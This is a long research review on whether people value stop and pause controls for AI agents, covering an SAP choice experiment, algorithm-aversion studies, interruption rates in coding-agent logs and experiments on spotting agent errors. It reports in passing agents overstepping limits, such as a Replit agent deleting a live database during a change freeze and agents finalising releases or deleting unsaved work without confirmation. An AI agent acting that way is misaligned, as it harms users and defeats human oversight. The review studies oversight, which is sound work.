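This also tells us how large an effect the experiment could reliably detect. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means that if an effect of a given size is real, the study will find a significant result four times in five. An estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, and the true effect has to be a further 0.84 standard errors out for 80% of estimates to clear that bar:

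detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × 2.58 ≈ 7.2 points

The experiment was too small to detect a five-point effect reliably, because it would produce a significant result only about half the time if the true effect were that size. The data are barely consistent with the button making no difference, and about equally consistent with it adding 10 points.

With twice as many respondents, about 215, a study would have 80% power to detect a five-point effect. Most of the tests proposed here would need more people, because they compare the button's effect in two groups. For instance, detecting a rise from 5 points to 10 would require around 450 people in each group, if responses are about as noisy as SAP's.

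However, imprecision can't explain the whole result. The top of the stop button's interval is well below the bottom of the warning's, so the button would probably still rank last on these screens in a larger study.

### An answer that costs nothing

People can call every feature in a survey essential without giving anything up, so a high score may mean only that nobody objects to the feature. Choosing between two screens requires them to make a trade-off.

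Chrzan and Golovashkina (2006), in *An empirical test of six stated importance measures*, asked 1,284 customers of casual restaurants to judge the importance of ten things, such as the taste of the food and a prompt greeting. Each person used two of six methods, picked at random. One method was an ordinary rating scale. The researchers chose strong labels for the scale to spread the answers out, but 81% of ratings were still "very important" or higher. About 8% of the people who used the scale gave all ten items the same rating.

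Another method, maximum difference scaling, showed people four items at a time and asked which was most important and which was least. Forcing people to choose revealed a large difference that barely showed in the ratings. Taste beat cleanliness by only 4.3 to 4.2 on the rating scale, but by 34.5 to 15.4 under maximum difference scaling, which divided 100 points of importance among the ten items.

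This explanation fits one part of the SAP puzzle very well. Respondents to the paper survey could require as many criteria as they liked, so the 86% who required the ability to intervene gave up nothing for it. We can learn little from their answers about how much they would sacrifice to have it.

The ease of calling everything important in a survey is a less convincing explanation for the change in order. In the restaurant study, taste came first under all six methods, and the average scores from any two methods were highly correlated (0.87 or more). Ratings exaggerated how much people cared about minor items, but the order didn't reverse as it did for intervention and accountability in SAP's research. Part of that reversal may come from the loose match between the survey's criteria and the features on the screens.

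One question in the SAP survey did force a trade-off by asking respondents to rank the eight design principles, and human control still came first. But that principle covered approval of critical decisions and knowing the agent's next steps as well as the power to intervene. The ranking therefore doesn't show that respondents would have put a stop button above the other features of human control.

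The survey and the experiment may both be right, because a feature can matter a great deal to someone's values and still have little effect on a particular purchase. Ittersum, Pennings and colleagues (2007), in *The Validity of Attribute-Importance Measurement*, reviewed the ten most common ways to measure a feature's importance and found that they often disagree. They argue that this is largely because importance has several dimensions and each method captures only some of them.

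Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, caution against reading conjoint results as majority preferences, so the two SAP figures don't necessarily conflict. Suppose 86% of respondents liked the stop button just enough to choose it 56 times out of 100 when the screens were otherwise identical, and the other 14% were indifferent. Overall, respondents would choose the button about 55% of the time, as the experiment found.

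To test whether the survey format caused the gap, researchers could give the same people two tasks. Participants would first choose the most and least important items from short lists that included a stop button, reasoning, sources and a low-confidence warning. Then they would choose between screens with those features. If the stop button ranked near the top in the first task but still barely affected the choice of screens, the lack of a trade-off in the original survey couldn't be the main reason for the gap.

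### Which explanations survive

The best explanation is that respondents pictured an agent that only recommends, because this explains why the display and the warning did well and the stop button did poorly. The uneventful picture probably contributed too. SAP's data can't separate these two explanations, since everyone judged the same scenario and nobody saw the agent fail. Quite possibly, people also took it for granted that they could stop the agent, but there is no direct evidence for this yet.

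The other explanations account for less of the result. Confusion would have to be implausibly common to explain the gap between the button and the warning, and unequal levels mainly explain why the display came out ahead. The lack of a trade-off explains why so many people asked for the ability to intervene, but not why the warning did better than the button. The size of the average effect is uncertain because the sample was small, and without a test for interactions, we can't tell whether the button matters more on some screens than on others.

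One experiment could test the three leading explanations together. It would vary whether the agent recommends or acts, whether respondents watch a good run or a bad one, and whether a screen without a button includes a notice that the user can't stop the agent. Each comparison would split the same sample in half, so about 900 people might be enough for all three.

A stop control could still be valuable for safety even if such a study found that the button had no effect on choice. An AMCE measures how a feature changes which product people pick before any work has begun. A stop control is mostly useful later, when a run goes wrong, and its value then depends on how much harm it prevents. People choosing between screens may badly misjudge that. They also may not be the ones harmed. A misloaded truck, for example, is a problem for the driver and the waiting customer, who had no part in choosing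 the agent.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies the ways agents fail their users, describes how people regained control in real incidents. They generally did so from outside the interface they had used to direct the agent, for example through a second device, an administrator or police entering an apartment. A working stop control could have been very valuable to those users, even if it had no effect on which agent they chose.

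## Do other experiments find that people value control over automated systems?

Yes, but how much people value control depends on what it lets them do. Researchers have used "control" to mean correcting a forecast, refusing an investment, approving a chat message and picking when an advertisement plays. The effects range from large to none.

People can have three kinds of control over an automated system. Control over the result lets a dispatcher change or refuse what the system produces, for instance by swapping the agent's chosen truck for another. Control over the process lets her decide how the system works, such as which carriers it searches. The power to halt lets her end or suspend the run, but doesn't by itself get her a better truck. SAP's stop/pause button offered only the power to halt, and it raised a screen's chance of being chosen by about five percentage points.

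### Correcting a forecast

People often avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still forecasts better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this "algorithm aversion" in 2015. Their paper *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) reports the best-known finding in this field, that giving people control over the result can reduce this aversion. People who could adjust an imperfect model's forecasts, even slightly, were more willing to use it, and their forecasts improved.

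Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 people and a new task. Participants forecast how many bikes people would rent in a given hour, based on the weather, the time and the type of day. They could earn a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. Before making 20 forecasts, they had to decide whether to rely on a model that was wrong by 80 bikes on average. Some would have to accept its numbers as they stood, while others could move each one by up to 50 bikes. (A third group could change the numbers freely, so they had no such decision to make.)

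When people could adjust the model, 74% relied on it, compared with 51% when they couldn't. The reported counts give a 95% interval of about 9 to 37 percentage points for this difference, so the effect is clearly real but its size is uncertain. The adjustment also wasn't very slight, since average demand was only 190 bikes.

Half the participants also saw charts of how each factor affected the model's forecasts. Among participants who had to decide whether to use the model, 64% of those who saw the charts relied on it, compared with 60% of those who didn't. That difference could easily be due to chance. This looks like the reverse of SAP's result, in which showing people more information worked far better than giving them a button.

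However, the features in the two experiments were very different. SAP's display described the job in progress, while the bike charts described the model in general, and participants saw the charts before they knew they would have to decide whether to use the model. The controls differed even more. Participants who thought the bike forecast was too high could lower it and perhaps earn a bigger bonus, while those who disliked SAP's loading plan could only halt the agent. The interval for the charts' effect also runs from about −11 to 18 points, so a useful effect is still possible.

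People who like having control don't always use it well. Bohlen and colleagues found that average errors were 128 bikes when people couldn't adjust the model, 110 when they could adjust it a little, and 100 when they could change it freely. But only 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, so most would have done at least as well by using its forecasts unchanged. Sele and Chugunova (2024) report in *Putting a human in the loop* that human involvement made people more willing to use automated decisions but also made the decisions less accurate.

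*Sense of Autonomy Enhances Consumer Decision Making with AI* (Syracuse University, 2025) describes two field experiments and several laboratory studies of AI product recommendations. Shoppers who felt that the AI was assisting them, rather than deciding for them, were more likely to buy and less likely to return what they bought. These studies are about a feeling of control, which a company might create by changing a few words without giving shoppers any new control.

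### The final say over money and dates

People may prefer to have control when it has no downside but give it up for a better result. Schaap and Bosse (2025) tested this in three experiments, reported in *Beyond algorithm aversion*. Participants chose whether a human expert or an algorithm would make a decision for them. Each option either gave the participant the final say or carried out its decision automatically, and each promised either a good outcome or a poorer one.

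In one experiment, people imagined investing 10% of their monthly income at an expected return of 3% or 21%. In another, they had a real £1 to invest at the same expected returns. The remaining experiment was about a dating service whose matches were 75% or 95% accurate. Participants gave their preference on a seven-point scale from "definitely the expert" to "definitely the algorithm".

| Decision | People | Effect of the final say, in scale points | Effect of the better outcome, in scale points |
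|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 211 | 0.5 (algorithm), 0.7 (human) | 2.4 (algorithm), 2.1 (human) |
| Real £1 investment | 210 | about 0.3 (algorithm), 0.1 (human) | 2.0 (algorithm), 1.9 (human) |
| Imagined dating match | 210 | 1.7 (algorithm), 1.7 (human) | 1.3 (algorithm), 1.2 (human) |

The paper gives no averages for the final say in the £1 experiment, so those two figures are estimates from its analysis of variance. Neither effect was statistically significant. (The abstract gives a total of 841 participants, but the three samples add up to 631.)

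People cared little about having the final say in investing but a great deal about it in dating. Control ranked second, far behind returns, in both financial experiments, though the wide gap between the 3% and 21% returns probably made it look less important.

Schaap and Bosse go too far in concluding that control isn't important when real money is at stake. The stake was £1, and people who refused the investment kept the money, so having the final say protected very little. The estimates from the two financial experiments are also close enough that chance could explain the difference.

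In the £1 experiment, participants saw buttons marked "BUY!" and "ABORT!" before the investment went ahead. Pressing "ABORT!" refused a proposed result, much as a dispatcher would at an approval prompt, whereas an agent's stop button halts work in progress.

### Approving an agent's messages

In *Autonomy Matters* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 450 people used an AI agent that spoke for them in a group chat, either a weekly work meeting or a family discussion about a trip. Participants first gave the researchers real personal information, including three things they didn't want the others in the chat to know. The software played the colleagues or relatives, so the participants' real colleagues and relatives never saw this information.

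The experiment had nine versions of the agent, with 50 people using each. The agent knew everything the participant had provided, only the harmless parts, or nothing personal. It also worked at one of three levels of autonomy:

- At the lowest level, participants approved or edited every message before the agent sent it.
- At the middle level, the agent sent most messages by itself but held any that seemed sensitive until the participant approved them.
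- At the highest level, participants could only watch.

The agent's level of autonomy did not significantly affect how willing people were to use it. Among people whose agent knew their secrets, those who could only watch were 0.1 points less willing, on a seven-point scale, than those who approved everything. Those whose agent had the middle level of autonomy were 0.7 points more willing than those who approved everything, but this difference could also be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless say their results support their prediction that people would be most willing to use an agent with the middle level of autonomy.

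The evidence on trust and privacy is better. When the agent knew the participant's secrets, the middle level reduced privacy concern by 0.8 points and raised trust by 0.5, compared with approving every message. These benefits disappeared when the agent knew only harmless information. When it knew nothing personal, privacy concern was about one point higher at the middle level than when people approved everything, perhaps because being asked about a message made them suspect a problem.

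These findings fit the idea that people value control over an outcome when it could hurt them. Of the 65 participants who noticed sensitive information and could edit the messages, 58 removed at least some of it.

The weak result for willingness to use the agent calls for some caution because each participant tried only one agent. Those who could only watch had no version with more control to compare it with, whereas SAP's respondents saw two screens at once. The estimate is also imprecise. Being unable to intervene could have lowered willingness by as much as 0.9 points or raised it by as much as 0.6.

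### Choosing how the system works

People may value control over a process only because it helps them get the result they want. *Choosing What You Want Versus Getting What You Want* (Hsu and Karahalios, 2024) tried to separate the benefit of having control from the benefit of getting that result. In the experiment, 45 people watched a YouTube video with a 15-second advertisement. Fifteen saw the advertisement before the video, 15 saw it halfway through, and 15 chose between those times.

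Thirteen of the 15 people given a choice picked the early advertisement. The group with a choice was no more satisfied than people who got the early advertisement without being asked, and its average satisfaction was slightly lower. Timing seemed to matter more, since people whose video was interrupted gave lower ratings.

With only 15 people in each group, this experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit of choosing. The paper reports no significant differences after correcting for multiple tests. (The smallest p-value, 0.011, would in fact survive a Bonferroni correction for the three questions about user experience, but it compares all three groups and doesn't isolate the effect of choice.)

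The interviews resemble SAP's research more closely. When Hsu and Karahalios asked all 45 participants how they would feel about video platforms offering this choice, 37 said something positive. The most common reason was that it would prevent interruptions, which a platform could also do by always putting the advertisement first. People can sincerely ask for a control because they want the result they expect from it.

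Hsu and Karahalios describe an older experiment by Sundar and Marathe that found something similar with news pages. People rated pages that researchers had tailored for them about as highly as pages they had customised themselves, but only if they had been reassured about privacy. Customising a page may have shown people how it used their data, so control over a process can also inform people about it.

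Professional forecasters seem to benefit more from having a choice. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites earlier research in which people who could choose the model and its settings were more satisfied and changed the forecasts less afterwards. They didn't always pick the best model but were often good at avoiding the worst. Forecasters have knowledge that can improve this choice, whereas choosing between two advertisement times requires almost none.

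### Halting an agent that has gone wrong

None of these experiments varied only the power to halt, unlike SAP's. The closest evidence comes from *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at Apple and Carnegie Mellon University watched people use an interrupt button while an agent made mistakes. The researchers recruited 20 employees of a large technology company who already knew something about such agents. A researcher in another room played the agent by controlling the mouse and keyboard.

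Each participant gave the agent six tasks on either a holiday rental site or a shopping site. The researcher did one task correctly, chose the wrong option in another and got stuck in a loop in a third. Other tasks involved an ambiguous request, a purchase and contacting someone on the user's behalf.

Many participants pressed the interrupt button, particularly when the agent made a mistake or got stuck, and they often wanted to give it a new instruction afterwards. One participant, whose agent was looking for a yellow product that didn't exist, wanted to stop it and tell it to forget about the colour and move on. Participants also wanted to take over for a few steps and then hand the task back, or to send the agent back to an earlier step without losing all its work.

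In these cases, halting was the first step towards changing the result. SAP's stop button may have done so poorly partly because respondents couldn't see whether they would be able to correct the agent and carry on. They might have chosen a button labelled "Stop and change the plan" more often, even with the same software behind it.

In the Apple study, Cheng and colleagues didn't compare agents with and without the button, measure how much people valued it or report exactly how many pressed it. Participants also knew that researchers were watching, so they probably paid closer attention than they would at work. Most said they wouldn't monitor an agent in full detail in real life, and one called the button "definitely not enough" for a user who isn't watching the screen.

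The best evidence is therefore that people value control over the result. They acted on this preference when money depended on their decision, and the main finding held up in a new experiment with a different task. The evidence for control over the process is mixed, and often can't separate the pleasure of choosing from the benefit of getting a better result. The evidence for the power to halt is weakest, partly because few experiments have isolated it. It would help to add another version to the group-chat experiment, in which the agent sends every message by itself but has a stop button.

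### Do higher stakes make people want more control?

People say they value control over automated systems. Participants in the Apple study wanted the agent to ask before doing anything irreversible, such as buying something they couldn't cancel. One participant thought people would soon let an agent pay for a pizza by itself but would hesitate over larger purchases. Others wanted the agent to check with them before starting a voice call to customer service, where the risk was social rather than financial.

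Besides the stakes, participants cared about how familiar they were with the task or website. One would want the agent to go step by step when registering a bus card for the first time, even though a mistake would do little harm. People were comfortable delegating on websites they knew well.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of agents in nine areas of life, and found that the amount of automation people wanted varied substantially between areas. They wanted less automation when they thought it would reduce their personal fulfilment and more when they expected it to save them money. Many wrote that they were happy for an agent to do most of the work as long as they kept some oversight or the final authority. These are survey associations, so they don't prove that changing the stakes would change anyone's preference.

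The dating experiment is stronger evidence that the kind of decision matters, because the researchers assigned the final say at random. People cared much more about having the final say in that experiment than in either investment experiment, although a bad date isn't obviously worse than losing a tenth of a month's income. One likely reason is that profit is easy to measure, while only the person going on the date can judge whether the match is good. Schaap and Bosse also suggest that a bad romantic decision can threaten someone's identity. But the experiments used different people and different kinds of benefit, so we can't be sure which of these differences mattered.

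If people mainly want control over personal judgments, SAP's scenario was unlikely to show a strong preference for control, because whether pallets fit on a truck has a fairly clear answer. Respondents might care more about stopping an agent that was rejecting job applicants or replying to an angry customer.

Hsu and Karahalios argue that automation will satisfy people only when the stakes are low, and point out that few would accept a career someone else chose for them, even if they would have picked it themselves. This is plausible, but their experiment tested only the timing of an advertisement. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked people how much autonomy they want in household robot tasks with different levels of risk. That too concerns how much of the work a person directs, rather than whether they have an emergency stop.

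A direct test of whether stakes affect how much people value a stop button would keep the task and screens the same and change only the cost of a mistake. Half the respondents could read that the dispatcher can cancel any booking for free, and the other half that each booking commits the company to €1,500. If they do, the second group should choose the stop button much more often.

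## How often do people interrupt agents, and who does it?

In studies of coding agents, developers interrupt roughly one turn in twenty, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. They correct the agent far more often after it has finished, when a stop button no longer helps. Most of the evidence comes from coding because software engineers were the first to use agents on a large scale.

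### How often people cut an agent short

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the API that other companies use to build agents on Anthropic's models. Anthropic could count interruptions in Claude Code because it runs the product and could follow whole sessions. Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

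A typical Claude Code session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). If interruptions were spread randomly across turns, a newcomer would interrupt about one session in five, and an experienced user nearly one in three.

Experienced users also let the agent do more without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in over 40%. Anthropic thinks both trends arise because newcomers check each action before it runs, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

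This change could explain the whole rise in interruptions only if people interrupt far more often in automatically approved sessions. Suppose the share of turns they interrupt stays fixed within each type of session. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% as automatic approval rises from 20% to 40%, they would have to interrupt about 21% of turns in automatically approved sessions and 1% in all others. A gap that wide is possible, but something else probably changed too. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks or have a better sense of when to step in.

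The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The comparison includes only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February 2026 had averaged about five a day. That group excludes people who tried the product and gave up, so we can't tell whether individuals interrupt more as they gain experience or whether people who interrupt more are more likely to keep using the agent.

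The Decoder, a technology news site, treated the increase as small, reporting that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Both readings are fair, since the rate nearly doubled but about 91% of experienced users' turns still ran without interruption.

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Recent versions start in Auto mode, so new users today may interrupt more often than those in the study.

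An independent dataset shows a similar rate. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had installed a tool that publishes their conversations with coding agents alongside their code. The second version of the dataset covers January to September 2026 and includes 589 users, who interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns. In one example, a user asked the agent to update a project's README file, but it began running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

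The interruption rate seems stable. It was 5% in the first version of SWE-chat, which had less than a third as many sessions, and it changed little from month to month.

SWE-chat's interruption rate is also lower than Anthropic's results would suggest. SWE-chat's users are early adopters of a new developer tool, so they should resemble Anthropic's experienced users, but they interrupted about as often as its newcomers. One likely reason is that the tool doesn't publish a session if the developer abandons all the agent's work, so the data would often omit runs that someone stopped and gave up on. The sample is also skewed, since about 16% of the sessions come from the code repository of Entire, the company that makes the logging tool.

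### Waiting until the agent has finished

Users in SWE-chat pushed back after the agent had finished in 45.7% of turns, about ten times as often as they interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues counted a message as pushback if the user corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken.

This figure is less certain than the interruption rate because Claude Code logs interruptions, while an AI model had to judge from the conversation whether each message was pushback. The model agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 messages. It also counted messages in which users changed their minds about what they wanted, so 45.7% isn't the share of turns in which the agent made a mistake.

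Developers have good reasons to let an agent finish its turn. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds in SWE-chat and 45 seconds in Anthropic's data, so the agent has often finished before anyone could tell it was going wrong. A developer can also usually discard bad code before it reaches customers, whereas a dispatcher can't correct a freight booking as easily once the agent has paid the deposit.

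Some agents work out of sight and return only a finished result. Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, examined 7,581 pull requests (proposed sets of changes that developers can accept or reject) from one such agent. They define an intervention as a comment that sends the agent back to work, which is different from stopping it partway. By that definition, 58% of the pull requests had no human intervention.

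Developers left unmerged 38% of the pull requests on which they gave the agent no feedback, compared with 22% of those on which they gave some, so a lack of feedback didn't mean that they were satisfied. The feedback may have improved the work, or developers may have commented only on work that was worth saving.

Correcting an agent late usually costs little in coding. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used an AI model to search 20,574 sessions for cases in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. (The sessions include 5,785 from SWE-chat's first version, so the two studies overlap.) They found 16,118 cases:

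| Cost to the developer | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Effort or lost trust only | 90.5% |
| Damage that was easy to reverse | 8.4% |
| Damage that was hard to reverse | 0.07% (11 cases) |
| None, or impossible to tell | 1.0% |

The 11 worst cases included an agent that finalised a software release without confirmation and one that deleted work the developer hadn't yet saved to the project's history. Five of these cases affected systems outside the project. These figures are approximate, because the AI model's ratings of the damage's severity matched those of human experts only 64% of the time.

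Tang and colleagues argue that this safety depends on developers' continuous oversight. Among problems that the log showed were resolved, the agent fixed 91% after the developer pushed back and only 3% without prompting. The argument is plausible, but the 91% figure is weak evidence for it because the study counts a problem only if a developer objected. It therefore omits most of the mistakes that agents fixed before anyone complained, as well as those that developers fixed by hand without objecting.

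### Do agents stop to ask before people stop them?

Anthropic and Baumann et al. disagree about whether Claude Code pauses to ask users questions more often than they interrupt it. Anthropic reports that it does, and that it asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann et al. report that in SWE-chat, it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. They call the gap surprising.

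| | Anthropic | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|
| People | Claude Code users in general | Developers who chose to publish their sessions |
| Period | Late 2025 to early 2026 | January to September 2026 |
| Turns that users interrupted | 5% (newcomers), 9% (experienced users) | 4.5% |
| How often the agent asked | More often than users interrupted | About 3% of turns |
| What counted as asking | An AI model's judgment of why the agent stopped | Apparently, use of a special question tool |

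Different definitions probably explain much of the disagreement. Claude Code has a tool that shows the user a question with possible answers, and SWE-chat's example of an agent asking for clarification is a use of this tool. The dataset contains about 8,600 such calls and 229,000 user prompts, or roughly four calls per hundred prompts, which fits the reported rate. But an agent can also end an ordinary reply with a question such as "Should I change the database too?" This could count as a request for clarification under Anthropic's method, but would probably count as a normal end to the turn under SWE-chat's.

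In Anthropic's breakdown, the agent stopped most often to offer a choice of approaches (35%). It also stopped to collect test results or diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for missing passwords or access (12%) and get approval (11%).

How often agents ask questions also depends on the kind of work. In SWE-chat, agents asked questions in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted them to write or restructure code, but in 2.7% when the user wanted an explanation or tests. A group of users who mostly wanted new code would therefore see more questions.

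The dates are a less convincing explanation, because the two periods overlap and the share of turns in which SWE-chat's agents asked questions stayed fairly stable from January to September. Differences between users could matter, since developers who publish their sessions may give clearer instructions, but neither study tests this.

SWE-chat is public, so researchers could settle much of the question by applying Anthropic's broader definition to the same sessions. An outside check would be valuable because Anthropic sells the agent and uses these findings to argue that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action.

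### Who interrupts, and why

Anthropic used its model, Claude, to infer why people interrupted from a sample of 500,000 interruptions, rather than asking them. The most common reason was to provide missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In 7% of cases users had enough help to carry on alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they changed the requirements. Preventing harm isn't among the common reasons, although some of the corrections may have prevented it.

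When researchers do ask developers, danger comes up more often. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, of whom 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. They could give several reasons for intervening:

- The agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction (65%).
- It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%).
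- It changed more than they had asked for (51%).
- It was about to modify files it shouldn't touch (35%).
- It was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%).

These are percentages of people, whereas Anthropic's are percentages of interruptions, so the two sets of results are compatible. For example, a developer might stop a dangerous command once a year but stop a misguided approach every day. In both studies, people mostly use the control to redirect the agent.

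In 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted in SWE-chat, the agent's last action was to leave its planning mode, although this action makes up only 0.1% of all agent actions. Baumann and colleagues conclude that people often step in just as the agent moves from planning to changing code. Claude Code asks the user to approve the plan at that point, so some of these interruptions may be refusals at the approval prompt.

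People differ greatly in how closely they supervise agents. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much independence they gave an agent in each of 11 activities, such as planning, testing and writing documentation. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities only 2%. The remaining 70% includes individual habits, such as trusting an agent with tests but not with security. All 11 activities were part of software development, so the task may matter more across a wider range of work.

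Inexperienced users may give up when others would correct the agent. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which a model rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. When sessions ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19% of theirs without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Novices here are new to the subject but may have used Claude Code for months, so they aren't the same group as the newcomers in Anthropic's other study. Still, an interruption rate could be low partly because many users quit when they don't know what to tell the agent.

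### Interruptions outside coding

Evidence from other kinds of work is thin. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, had 20 people each do 20 tasks with an agent that controlled a web browser, such as finding a flight or checking the trade-in value of a game. Participants could pause the agent, take over and hand the task back. They did 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in an average set task themselves, and 0.9 of 7.0 steps in tasks they had chosen. (The paper also gives a total for human steps that is about three times what these averages imply, so the true level is uncertain.)

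Participants stepped in to correct mistakes, to add preferences they hadn't thought to mention, and to get past menus or login puzzles the agent couldn't handle. Some stopped the agent before it could make a mistake they couldn't undo, especially if it had already failed at the same task.

Guo and colleagues sorted participants into four styles. "Hands-off" users intervened rarely or not at all, so the researchers left them out when training models to predict interventions. "Takeover" users stepped in rarely and late, then usually finished the job themselves. "Hands-on" users intervened often, and "collaborative" users made short corrections and returned control to the agent. The researchers' grouping method always produces as many groups as they request, so results from 20 people can't show that there are exactly four types of user. But participants varied widely, even though everyone had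 the same agent and half the tasks were identical.

In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) studied when people change how much they control by having eight club chess players share each move with an AI. One partner picked the type of piece and the other decided where to move it, and the player could swap roles before every turn. Players swapped in 133 of 381 choices, more often in fragile positions, where a mistake could decide the game.

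Moves after a swap were slightly worse on average. Swapping may have distracted the players, but they also swapped more in difficult positions, where good moves are harder to find. The analysis treats the 381 choices as independent even though they came from only eight people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

Only three of the eight players behaved as they had said they would. The players had stated their preferences for partners of known strength but then played with an AI whose strength they didn't know, so some may have adjusted to the partner they got. The mismatch is therefore not clear evidence of another gap between what people say about control and what they do.

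Anthropic's data on other companies' agents cover more kinds of work, with only about half of the actions in software engineering. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of all the actions. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, perhaps because nobody can check every step of a long job. However, these figures count approvals and ordinary instructions as well as interruptions, and Anthropic found that its model sometimes wrongly classified actions as involving a person.

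### What an interruption rate says about a control's value

The value of a stop control depends on both how often people use it and how much harm each use prevents. A rarely used control can still be valuable, just as a fire alarm makes a building safer even though it seldom rings for a real fire.

In an invented example, a developer interrupts an agent on 9% of turns and saves two minutes each time. At €40 an hour, that is worth €12 per hundred turns. A dispatcher who stops one freight booking in 500, and avoids a €1,500 mistake each time, saves €300 per hundred bookings. The dispatcher uses the button 45 times less often but gets 25 times as much value from it.

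A low interruption rate can also have causes unrelated to the stop button's value. The agent may make few mistakes, or an approval prompt may catch them first. It may be that nobody is watching, or that the product doesn't let anyone intervene, as with the browser agents that Staufer and colleagues describe. An automatic safeguard may also reduce the need to intervene. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that detects when a coding agent is going off course and redirects it. In live tests at a company with thousands of developers, engineers intervened less often per session when the system was running. They would still need a stop button for any mistakes the system missed.

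Rare use of stop controls may still help explain SAP's result. If the respondents seldom interrupted agents in their own work, they had little reason to look for a stop button when choosing a screen. The experiment didn't record how often they interrupted agents.

A high interruption rate doesn't prove that oversight works. At least 17% of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample happened because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive, and stopping a slow agent that is doing the right thing doesn't prevent harm. Anthropic reasonably takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but users who monitor actively could interrupt 9% of turns and still miss every dangerous one.

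The rate also combines turns that last a few seconds with a small number that last most of an hour, and people have far more opportunity to interrupt the long ones. To judge whether a stop control works, a company would need to record how many harmful actions its agents began, how many of those actions people stopped in time, and how often people stopped an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

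## Can people tell when an agent needs stopping?

People often can't tell when an agent needs stopping. In experiments, people checking an agent's work missed between a third and three fifths of its errors, and many were confident that nothing was wrong.

A stop button helps only if someone notices the problem before the damage is done. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a founder's live database during a freeze on all changes. The founder found out after the deletion was complete, too late to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* includes this case among its 695 incidents. Its classification separates failures in which nobody intervened in time from those in which an intervention or handover failed.

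In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that a pause button doesn't help users who can't tell when to press it. To intervene well, people need to know what the agent is capable of, see what it is doing, have real control over it and act in time. Passi and Singh think developers focus on ways to intervene because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. The activity display is meant to provide that account.

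### Finding errors in a finished run

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested several displays for Magentic-UI, a research agent that operates a web browser. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The display listed the agent's plan, every action and summaries of groups of actions, alongside a live view of the browser and saved screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants in those attempts noticed the estimate, but none of the three reached the right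 answer.

The display could mislead people. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

In the second study, participants looked at completed tasks and judged whether each answer was correct. They used three shorter displays, with the full record still available beside them:

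- **Flowchart:** the agent's main actions in order.
- **Citation:** a written justification with links to screenshots.
- **Specification:** a checklist of what a correct answer required, plus the assumptions the agent had made.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
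| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

The percentages imply that participants caught 9, 12 and 15 wrong answers out of 23. Those differences could be due to chance, and each display came with different tasks, so some errors may have been harder to spot than others. The participants' explanations are more informative. Many who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely because the sequence of steps can look sensible even when the agent carried out one of them badly.

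For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full record. Clicking on a requirement took people to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the original one, and half of the answers were wrong. The published averages imply these counts:

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
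| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
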